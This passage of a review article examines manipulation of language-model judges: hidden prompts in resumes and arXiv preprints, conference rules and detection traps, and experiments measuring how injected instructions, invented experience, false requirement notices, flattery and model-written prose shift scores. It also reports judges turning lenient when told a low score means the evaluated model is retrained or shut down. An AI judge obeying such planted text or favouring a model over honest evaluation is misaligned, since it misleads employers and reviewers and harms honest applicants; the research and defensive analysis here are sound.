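The share of instructions in the matching product, whose resumes are all recent, is about twice that in the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign of possible growth, but it could also reflect a difference between the two pools of applicants.

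### Is it increasing?

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the prevalence of hidden text "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years", but it appears to fall in their newest figures.

In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024. By the second half of 2025 it was down to 0.67%, back in the old range. The matching product only has data from mid-2024 on. Its rate also fell, from around 1.5% at the start to around 1.0% in late 2025, though it varied a lot from month to month.

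Zhang and colleagues describe the recent decline as modest, but in the tracking systems the rate fell by more than two fifths, from 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67%. If the resumes are spread evenly over the 13 half-years, each half-year has about 8,700, so those rates correspond to about 105 and 58 resumes. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but a change in where the resumes came from might, because the data combine job boards, careers sites, employee referrals and other sources.

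The number of resumes with hidden text kept growing in the matching product, because the number of resumes passing through it grew faster than the rate of hidden text fell. Zhang and colleagues estimated the number with hidden text by multiplying each month's rate by that month's number of resumes. The total should matter to employers who have to deal with these resumes, but it isn't evidence that applicants have become more willing to cheat. Nobody can make the same estimate for the tracking systems, because the full number of resumes is unknown.

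Zhang and colleagues didn't ask any applicants about the rise and the fall, and they present their explanations as conjecture. They think applicants learned about prompt injection from publicity in 2023, including stories about the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour, and from a security organisation's ranking of it as the top threat to language model applications. They suspect applicants later became more cautious as employers caught on.

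The first explanation, at least in its simple form, fits the numbers poorly. If the resumes are spread evenly, a rise from 0.7% to 1.2% in 2024 means almost 90 extra resumes with hidden text, but the tracking systems contain only about 45 resumes with instruction injection from the whole six and a half years. Most of the extra resumes must therefore have contained hidden keywords or similar content rather than prompt injections. Perhaps news about AI in hiring made applicants more anxious about software in general, and they used the method they already knew, but the data aren't enough to tell.

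### Who does it?

Zhang and colleagues also compared groups of applicants. Most of the differences are small, and several rest on very few people.

People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than people with bachelor's degrees, at 1.26% against 1.07% in the matching product and 1.14% against 0.95% in the tracking systems. People with PhDs had the lowest rates, at 0.56% and 0.57%, but these come from only seven resumes in the matching product and five in the tracking systems. In the matching product, the PhD rate would have reached the average with about 15 resumes instead of seven.

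Among experience groups in the matching product, people with 15 to 20 years of work had the highest rate, at 1.40% (48 resumes). The rate was about 0.8% among those with more than 20 years. The experience groups differed less in the tracking systems, ranging from 0.76% to 1.08%.

By job title, entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because young applicants face the most competition and executives have the most at stake. The result for executives doesn't fit well with the low rate among people with over 20 years of experience, who presumably include many of them.

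The technology, information and media sector had the most flagged resumes, with 279 in the matching product and 180 in the tracking systems. Its rates were about 1.26% and 1.04%, close to the averages, so it led mainly because many applicants work in it. Entertainment and real estate had higher rates, each based on 13 resumes or fewer. Among occupations, marketing and project management were above average in both sets. A language model assigned the sectors and occupations, which adds some error.

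In the matching product, the rate was 1.29% in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. Africa, South America and Oceania had too few cases to report. These figures would not help an employer decide whom to suspect, since about 99% of nearly every group had no detected hidden text. Zhang and colleagues also warn against using them to prejudge applicants.

### Did it get anyone a job?

Nobody knows how often hidden text in a resume works. The resumes don't show who was interviewed or hired, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the hidden text on live systems, to avoid harming real applicants. The count therefore measures only how often people try it. An applicant deciding whether to hide a list of skills has no better information, and may believe the trick works because a friend who used it got an interview.

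### Hidden text in research papers

The other documented case comes from peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Some reviewers use a chatbot.

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts before peer review, contained hidden text asking AI tools for favourable treatment. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science.

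Lin searched for similar wording that month and found it in 18 preprints. Ten had a demand for a positive review, three had an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two had both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, listing the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, which cover biology, medicine, psychology and the social sciences, or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

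Eighteen papers is a small count and can't be turned into a rate. Lin calls it a lower bound. Hidden text benefits authors most while a paper is under review, and they can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Conference submissions are often confidential, so outsiders can't search them. More than a year later, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) still cites the count of 18.

Many of the papers used nearly identical wording. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied the text from one another, which may well be right. But a search for known phrases would mostly miss papers whose authors wrote their own instructions or hid something subtler. This limitation may also help explain why every known paper uses instruction injection while resumes mostly contain data injection. A simpler reason is that a reviewer has no list of required skills, so a hidden list of keywords would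 have little to match.

### What the researchers said

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that inserting the text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would not tolerate it.

A Waseda professor defended putting text that only an AI can read into papers, arguing that it serves as a check on "lazy reviewers" because many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI.

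Lin doesn't accept this defence. Someone who wanted to catch such reviewers could ask the model for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper, but the hidden text in these papers asked for praise. An author who receives a glowing review that way has caught a lazy reviewer but has an incentive not to report it.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* took the same view in a statement added on July 11, 2025. It classes hidden text as scientific misconduct if the author intends it to obtain a favourable review. ICML argued that its ban on AI reviewing didn't excuse such authors, just as a ban on reviewers taking bribes wouldn't excuse an author who offered one. The organisers had found "a handful of cases" among the accepted papers. They let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but they reported the authors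 to the conference's oversight committee and board.

### The rules in 2026

The penalties are now much harsher. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and lets the organisers reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote the offending one, even if some of the co-authors didn't know about it. ICML also keeps a list of people who break its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warns heads of research groups that one student's hidden sentence could get all their submissions rejected. ICML tells reviewers in its instructions that it runs detectors on the papers. In February 2026 it made an exception for authors whose hidden text only tries to reveal whether a reviewer used a language model, roughly the same distinction Lin had made.

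Under the 2026 policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an author who hides a request for praise in a paper has attempted collusion, a secret arrangement between author and reviewer. If a reviewer then submits the positive review that the model produced, both the author and the reviewer are responsible, even if they have never communicated.

Journals are less consistent about whether reviewers may use AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, of which 46% banned it, 32% allowed it within limits and 22% gave no guidance.

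*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 ICML 2026 reviewers used language models after explicitly agreeing not to. They did so in 795 reviews, about 1% of all the reviews the conference received, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers. Those rejections were unrelated to hidden text in papers, for which the study gives no figures. The violations do show that text hidden in a submission can reach a language model even when the reviewer has agreed not to use one.

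The organisers caught these reviewers by hiding their own instructions in every submitted PDF, asking any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, did something similar later in 2026. NeurIPS bars reviewers from sharing submissions with language models it hasn't approved.

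Some reviewers objected to being treated as suspects. The trap also misled Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who saw the hidden text when he converted a NeurIPS paper to a Word document and assumed that the authors had put it there. He initially rejected the paper, and changed his mind only after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other reviewers discussing it online. The NeurIPS committee has been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers, but Auer thinks that other papers may have been rejected for the same reason.

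## Does text aimed at the judge raise the score?

Controlled experiments can show whether manipulation works, unlike counts of hidden text. Researchers give a judge the same submission with and without added text, or in two wordings, and compare the verdicts. The subject's real quality stays the same, so a consistent rise in score must come from the change in text.

The effect depends heavily on the judge and the kind of text. Several of the strongest models of late 2025 mostly ignored simple instructions, while smaller and older models often obeyed them. The effects of false evidence, flattery and polished prose are harder to assess, because researchers have mostly tested them on other judges and measured them in other ways.

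### Instructions to the judge

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that text aimed at the judge can score higher than real answers. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks language models by having a version of GPT-4 compare their answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. Their "null model" gave the same text in reply to every request, and its win rate was 86.5% after the test's correction for answer length. The best verified real model had 57.5%. The text included an instruction injection and confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers. Zheng and colleagues developed the text without using the test's own requests, and it also matched or beat the best real models on two other tests.

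Researchers have since moved from single demonstrations to large sets of attacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a project called RobustJudge that tried 15 attack methods on 12 models. One method succeeded every time against three small open models. Changing the judge's prompt template could change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a success rate measured on one model may not hold for the same model with a different template.

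Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, tested newer models on a task closer to ordinary marking. They used 144 papers, half by university students and half longer research papers by professionals. The judges marked each paper out of 10, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each of five criteria such as structure and use of evidence. The researchers set the marking so that most papers would score near the middle of the scale, which left room for scores to rise.

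Each paper had seven versions. One was a control with no injection. The other six contained an instruction to award full marks, written as either one sentence or a long paragraph and placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Every judge graded every version ten times, giving 1,440 gradings per judge and condition.

Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10, but the effect varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed in any condition. GPT-5.2's scores changed only slightly, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Long instructions at the beginning or middle of the professional papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points, but instructions at the end had no effect.

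GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, did much worse. The scores it gave rose by nearly 20 points on average, or about two marks out of 10. Long instructions at the end of a paper had the largest effect.

The models that resisted injections rarely mentioned them. The three stronger models pointed out an injection in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0.1%. A teacher grading with Claude would usually get the right mark without learning that the student had tried to cheat.

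With some judges, the instruction counts against the subject. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), notes addressed to the evaluator raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from 74.6% to 88.1%. This suggests that Haiku treated a note as evidence against the answer containing it. The same kind of note succeeded 77.3% of the time against Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model. A subject who doesn't know which model will judge the submission therefore can't tell whether an instruction will help or hurt.

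### False evidence and altered requirements

An applicant can also try to change what the judge believes. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared four kinds of hidden text in resumes:

- an instruction to rate the applicant highly
- a list of keywords from the job advertisement
- invented work experience that fits the job
- a false notice that the employer has relaxed its requirements

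The first is instruction injection and the next two are data injection. The false notice is a mixture of both, because the version in the experiment also included statements about what verdict to give.

The researchers used 150 pairs of real LinkedIn job postings and profiles and inserted each kind of text in four places. The judge rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the rating was at least one level higher than for the unaltered resume. The researchers tested nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings. The table gives the success rates for seven of the twelve configurations, averaged over the four places and with no defence.

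| Judge | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Altered requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 7.3% | 28.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
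| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Altered requirements worked best in nine of the twelve configurations. Hidden keywords, the most common kind of hidden text in real resumes, worked worst in nearly all of them. Apart from the two GPT-5 configurations with minimal reasoning, the success rate for keywords was between 7% and 23%. Some of those successes may be chance, because the models ran at settings that add some randomness, so the same resume can score higher on a second reading. Real applicants may still gain from keywords if an older filter screens the resume before the language model.

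Invented experience worked better than keywords against every judge. A judge that accepts it is weighing the evidence as the employer asked, but the evidence is false. This is a different error from mistaking the applicant's words for the employer's. The judges in this experiment even received the formatting code that hid the text, a clue that some real screeners lack because plain text extraction drops it.

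Hidden text raised acceptance even for candidates who were not borderline. Three people with hiring experience independently assessed 61 of the pairs, and all three rejected the same 19 candidates. The models accepted 5.3% of these candidates as potential or strong matches without an attack and 42.2% with one, the latter averaged over models, kinds of text and placements. Nineteen candidates is a small sample, but disagreement about what counts as qualified is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

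More reasoning cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 mini from about 95% at the minimal setting to about 20% at the high one. Mu and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models are vulnerable because their safety training focuses on harmful outputs, and a favourable verdict on a resume is harmless in itself. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 mini resisted most attacks when it reasoned for longer. But more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent attacks. For GPT-OSS 120B, the high setting lowered the success rate of instructions only from 16.2% to 11.9%, and invented experience worked slightly better than at the low setting.

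### Why the two studies disagree

Wanjura and colleagues conclude that the strongest models largely resist injection, while Mu and colleagues find resume screening broadly vulnerable. The findings differ partly because the two groups tested different models. Most of the resume judges were small or built for low cost, and several were older than the models that graded the papers. In the closest comparison, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed most of the instructions in resumes, while its successor, GPT-5.2 with no reasoning, was hardly affected by those in papers. That looks like progress between versions, although the tasks and instructions also differed.

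The two studies also tested different content. The attacks on papers used only instructions, while three of the four attacks on resumes added false information about the candidate or the job. A model that ignored every instruction in the papers could still treat a made-up employer on a resume as real.

The studies also measure success differently, with the grading study reporting how far the average score moved and the resume study reporting what share of verdicts rose. GPT-4o mini was tested in both, and looks very vulnerable to instructions in the first (nearly 20 points) and fairly resistant in the second (12.6%). The two results may be compatible. Resume verdicts have three levels, so each rise covers half or all of the scale. If 12.6% of verdicts rise and none fall, the average rises by between 6.3% and 12.6% of the scale. In the grading study, long instructions were up to six times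 as effective on GPT-4o mini as single sentences. If that ratio held throughout, an average of 20 points would mean about 6 points for single sentences and 34 for long paragraphs. The instruction in the resumes was short, so its effect would be close to that of a short instruction in a paper.

The altered requirements may also have worked partly because of their length. They were much longer than the instruction and repeated their claim in several forms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the amount of text.

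The most effective place to insert text aimed at the judge depends on the judge. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to text at the end of the document in both studies, while Gemini 3 Pro ignored instructions there. In Mu and colleagues' results, the end of the resume was the most effective position in only four of the twelve configurations, although they write that it is consistently the most effective. Structured fields such as the candidate's name or location were the most effective in six.

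How the employer sets up the prompt can matter as much as any of this. In a study of 210 resumes and four models, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that instructions in resumes succeeded up to about 96% of the time when the prompt did not clearly separate the resume from the employer's rules, and less than 6% of the time when it did.

### Flattery and other appeals

A subject can try to persuade the judge without giving it instructions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested this on mathematics, where an appeal should make no difference. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to up to 100 questions from each of six collections. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal.

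The researchers tried seven kinds of appeal, which they named as follows:

- *consistency*: the judge has approved similar work before
- *majority*: most people agree with the solution
- *authority*: an expert has checked it
- *flattery*: the judge is perceptive
- *reciprocity*: the writer's effort deserves something in return
- *pity*: the writer worked under difficult conditions
- *identity*: a judge that values logic will naturally agree

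In the detailed results, which cover four judges, the largest effect of a single appeal was an 8% increase, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5's average score on a set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity raised the average most often, in 22 and 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and collection, respectively. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven.

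Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable. This overstates the results for GPT-4o, whose average score rose in 14 of 42 comparisons and fell in the other 28. Claiming that most people agreed lowered its scores on all six collections, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. Only appeals to consistency and reciprocity raised its scores more often than they lowered them. They also report an average rise for each appeal, such as 3.55% for consistency, but they calculate it only from cases where the score rose, which makes the effect positive even for pity.

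Appeals also influenced choices between two solutions. The researchers had one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compare two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders. The first set of solutions won 36% of the comparisons when neither set contained an appeal, and 42% when the first set contained the consistency appeal. The other set's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. On balance, the appeal seems to have broken ties more than it overturned clear decisions.

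Combining two appeals had a larger effect, up to 10.6% on one collection for the same judge. Appeals raised scores more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion-parameter version, so larger models were not reliably safer. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some appeals, including those to consistency, but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to strengthen the effect, because the judge used the appeal in its justification.

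Appeals don't always work. Zheng and colleagues also tried null models that output only self-praise, and these won less than 1% of their comparisons. They were competing with real answers to the request. In the mathematics experiment, the flawed solutions at least looked like solutions, so the appeal only had to make the judge a little more lenient.

Calm, plausible prose may mislead a judge as much as open flattery. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) covers 41 techniques for writing explanations aimed at judges that process images as well as text. Three models closely agreed on how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, but their ratings had almost no correlation with how much the explanations harmed the judges' performance. Removing persuasive rhetoric might therefore leave the most misleading text in place.

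Recent models can also change their verdicts when someone argues with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, covers nine frontier models and 14 judging tasks. Prepared objections reversed between 25% and 71% of verdicts, and another language model arguing against the judge reversed between 62% and 91%. The reversals almost always made the judges less accurate on balance. A job applicant normally can't reply to the screener, so these figures don't measure the effect a submission can have. They show that frontier judges can be swayed by bad arguments, even if some ignore commands.

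### Prose from a language model

Many applicants ask a chatbot to improve their resume without thinking about the judge, and the employer may use the same chatbot to screen it. Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) tested whether this gives applicants an advantage. They collected 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots became common, and had several language models write a new summary for the top of each resume using the facts in the rest of it. A judge then picked the stronger of two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the same model as the judge.

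The researchers measure the judge's bias as

bias = P(judge picks its own summary) − P(judge picks the other)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a bias of 82 percentage points means the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time. GPT-4o had this bias after a statistical adjustment for length, tone, sentence structure and other features that might reflect quality. The other large models had biases of 67 points or more. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, had a bias of 28 points, and the smallest Llama model had no significant preference for its own writing.

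Better writing could explain some of this, if the adjustment missed part of the difference in quality. Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare samples of the summaries. The judges tended to choose their own versions even where the human raters preferred the original. The bias was usually weaker, but still present, when the model only polished the applicant's existing summary.

"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this effect. Before the adjustment for quality, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 and 15.5 points, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own. When the human raters' choices were used as the standard of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for itself over another model.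 The large effect is a preference for language model prose over human prose, and an applicant could probably get most of the benefit by using any good chatbot.

The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had four interview places and ten resumes, five with summaries written by humans and five with summaries written by the judge's model. Depending on the occupation, the resumes with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

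They also tried two remedies. The table gives the bias against human-written summaries, in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Judge told to disregard who wrote the text | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The majority vote looks like the better remedy, but two coin tosses would do much of the same work. Suppose the main judge picks its own summary with probability p and the other two members of the panel vote at random. The panel then picks that summary with probability

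¾p + ¼(1 − p)

because the main judge needs at least one of the two random votes to win, and loses if both go against it. This halves the bias, from 2p − 1 to p − ½. GPT-4o's bias would fall from 82 points to 41 without anybody on the panel having better judgment. Random votes would also halve the judge's preference for the stronger resume when one really is stronger. The small models may not have voted at random, but a fall in bias alone doesn't show that the panel chooses well.

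The judges in this experiment saw only two short summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compared judgments with and without the rest of the application. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10, four times each, using the letter alone, the CV alone or both.

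When the judges saw only the letter, candidates with letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates. Those with letters from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. Once the judges also had the CV, the largest advantage for any writing model fell to 0.12 points. Judges also showed only small preferences for their own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none.

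Small differences can still change who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job all use Llama 3.1 8B and the 25 weaker ones all use DeepSeek V3.2. Random variation in the scores keeps about two of the stronger candidates off the shortlist even when everyone uses the same model. The difference in models displaces another 1.8 on average, which roughly doubles the number of mistakes. With some judges, it displaces as many as 3.2.

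Pagan and colleagues traced these preferences to measurable features of the letters. Similarity to the job advertisement mattered most, nearly three times as much as the next feature, ease of reading. This resembles the old keyword filter, except that the judge responds to similar meaning as well as identical words. All the letters for a given candidate and job describe the same career, so the additional similarity comes from wording and emphasis, not better qualifications.

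The smaller effects in this study don't refute the earlier one, because no human wrote any of the letters. The study shows that the choice of chatbot matters little once the judge has a CV to read. It didn't test whether a CV also helps people who write without a chatbot catch up, and Pagan and colleagues expect that gap to be larger.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict may influence it, even though this information is neither evidence of quality nor praise. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, label 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the judge's prompt was neutral. In the other three, it said that the model under evaluation would be retrained if it scored low, shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users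 if it scored high.

All three messages tended to make the judges more lenient, especially towards responses that were subtly harmful and open to interpretation. In the most prominent case, the share that DeepSeek-R1 labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users, although this would presumably have made a sensible judge stricter.

The usual effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that the unsafe rate fell by an average of about 3 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, but a simple average of the 72 comparisons in their full tables gives a fall of only about 1.6 points. The average fall was about 2.7 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other. The rate fell in 46 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in ten.

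The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They take this as proof that the influence is invisible. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would likely appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so a count of exactly zero may mean that the search didn't work properly.

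The messages were in the judge's instructions, which a subject normally can't edit. A student could write in an essay that they will lose a scholarship if they get a low mark, but this experiment does not show how that would affect the score. The closest test is in the mathematics experiment, where the pity appeal usually failed.

### Do newer judges resist instructions better than wording?

They probably do when the instructions are simple and the judge is one of the strongest models, but none of these experiments directly compares instructions with persuasive wording. The good results on instructions come mainly from models of late 2025. The mathematics experiment used older judges, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini. The cover letter study used recent judges, but it compared one chatbot's prose with another's. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same current judges the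 same submissions, once with an instruction and once with persuasive wording, and measure both effects on one scale.

The difference is likely to last. Applicants never need to tell the screener what verdict to give, so a developer can train a model to ignore or penalise any sentence that does so without losing useful information. The developer can't train it to ignore wording, because the evidence about the applicant comes in words. The model can at most learn to discount particular habits of style, which applicants can then change.

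A judge that resists simple attacks may still fail against better ones. The version of GPT-4 that judged the null model gave almost no wins to plain self-praise and resisted some other crude attacks, but a more carefully designed text beat it. Wanjura and colleagues used only simple instructions and say that more sophisticated ones could have larger effects. Their results don't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would also resist a text refined against them.

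False evidence is the largest gap. Invented work experience fooled every resume judge at least some of the time, and the strongest models in the grading study were not tested on it. Their resistance to instructions is a poor guide to how they would do, because an invented job contains no instruction to refuse.

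## What happens when many subjects manipulate at once?

Most experiments on manipulation change one submission and leave the competing submissions unchanged. Real applicants can all follow the same advice or ask the same chatbot. When everyone in a pool manipulates, the advantages cancel out, but anyone who stops alone might do worse. The employer can also lose information that applications used to provide. In the best-studied market, the most able workers are likely to be worse off.

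### One manipulator in ten

Baxi and colleagues had judges rank ten resumes for an IT support job, in pools with one manipulator and pools with several. The synthetic resumes followed a single template, with years of experience as the measure of quality. In the equal pool, all ten candidates had five years, the minimum for the job. In the unequal pool, five had five years and five had ten. The researchers inserted either a sentence of praise or an order to the judge into each manipulator's resume, then compared the resume's rank with its rank when nobody in the pool manipulated.

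The table gives the average number of places a lone manipulator gained over 100 rounds and the share of rounds in which it rose.

| Judge | Manipulator | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unequal pool, ten years | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unequal pool, five years | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Equal pool | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
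| GPT-4o mini | Unequal pool, ten years | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Unequal pool, five years | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 raised a lone manipulator in the equal pool almost as far as possible. An honest resume there has an average rank of 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places puts the manipulator at about 1.3.

Baxi and colleagues' statement that manipulation "occasionally" lets weaker candidates outrank stronger ones understates the effect of orders to DeepSeek-V3.2. Five people in a pool of ten can't have an average rank worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 puts the less experienced manipulator at an average rank of 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Praise worked less consistently. It raised less experienced candidates in only 41% of rounds, but those rises must have averaged more than seven places to produce an overall gain of 3.0.

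The researchers also conclude that manipulation works less well on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for three of the four combinations of judge and text. The exception is orders to DeepSeek-V3.2, where the average over the two groups is 4.2 places, slightly more than in the equal pool.

Two of the table's figures for GPT-4o mini are hard to reconcile, and one of them may be wrong. If praise raised a resume in only 7.4% of rounds and the average gain was 0.64 places, nearly every success must have moved the resume from last place to first.

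### Several manipulators

The researchers then added the text to more resumes, trying the different possible groups of manipulators of each size over 30 rounds. In the equal pool, manipulators gained less with DeepSeek-V3.2 as their number grew, and their success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten resumes contained the text. GPT-4o mini showed the same decline when the text gave orders, but praise had little effect on it regardless of the number of manipulators. In the unequal pool, where only one of the two experience groups manipulated at a time, gains also shrank as more of that group manipulated.

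Candidates' average gain from manipulation declines as more of them manipulate, and Baxi and colleagues infer from this that screening becomes more resilient. Much of the decline follows from arithmetic. The ranks from 1 to 10 always add up to 55, so when all ten candidates manipulate, their average gain in rank is zero whatever the judge does.

Consider a judge that obeys completely and puts every manipulator above every honest candidate. If k of ten equal candidates manipulate, they fill the top k places and have an average rank of (k + 1)/2. Their average gain is

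5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

If the judge had no resistance at all, the average gain per manipulator would fall steadily, from 4.5 places with one manipulator to 2.5 with five, 1 with eight and 0 with ten.

The success rate is better evidence. If this obedient judge keeps the eight manipulators in their original order, each of them rises when at least one of the two honest candidates used to be above it, which happens two thirds of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate with eight manipulators was close to zero, so the text does seem to work less well when many candidates use it. A judge can't follow eight instructions that each favour a different candidate, and perhaps it relies on the resumes instead.

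The fixed total also means that the others lose whatever places a lone manipulator gains. Baxi and colleagues did not measure effects on honest candidates, but if one resume gains 4.158 places, the other nine must lose an average of 0.46 places each. The loss is less evenly spread in a shortlist, where a manipulator who takes one of four interview places from an honest candidate harms only that candidate.

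### Would it pay to stop?

A candidate deciding whether to manipulate needs to know how she would do if she stayed honest and the others didn't change their behavior. The experiment instead compares her with a pool in which nobody manipulates, so it doesn't measure this.

The two answers can differ greatly when the judge is obedient. Suppose ten equal candidates each choose whether to include an order to the judge, and m of the other nine do so. If the tenth candidate joins them, she shares the top m + 1 places and has an average rank of (m + 2)/2. If she stays honest, she shares the places below the m manipulators and has an average rank of (m + 11)/2.

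| Others who manipulate | Her rank if honest | Her rank if she manipulates | Benefit of manipulating | Gain over an honest pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Baxi and colleagues measure the quantity in the last column, which falls to zero. The benefit of manipulating stays at 4.5 places throughout. If that benefit outweighs the effort and risk of adding an order, every author adds one. Their average rank is then the same as before, but they have all taken on the effort and risk. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that nobody cheated.

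Real judges follow the inserted text less reliably, and if the text has less effect when many subjects use it, the benefit of using it may shrink too. Baxi and colleagues could probably check this without new experiments, because they stored the judges' rankings for many overlapping groups of manipulators. They could compare how the same resume ranks with and without the text while the other resumes stay the same.

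Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, asked Bing and Perplexity, which use language models to answer searches, to recommend one of four competing products. They varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. An honest page did better if it started manipulating too, however many rivals already were. But all the sellers got fewer recommendations than they would have if nobody had manipulated. This was possible because a search engine can decline to recommend anything, whereas a strict ranking must put somebody first. Similarly, an employer who distrusts all the applicants can leave a job unfilled. Newer search engines may resist the same text.

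Visible edits to web pages have a much weaker effect. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of rewriting, such as a more authoritative tone or more fluent prose, on six types of product descriptions and articles. With GPT-4o mini choosing what to cite, only three of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant gain, and the largest was about a third of a place. Moving a retail product's description to the top of the model's input gained it 2.8 places. An employer whose judge ranks a whole pool should therefore shuffle the resumes, as Baxi and colleagues did.

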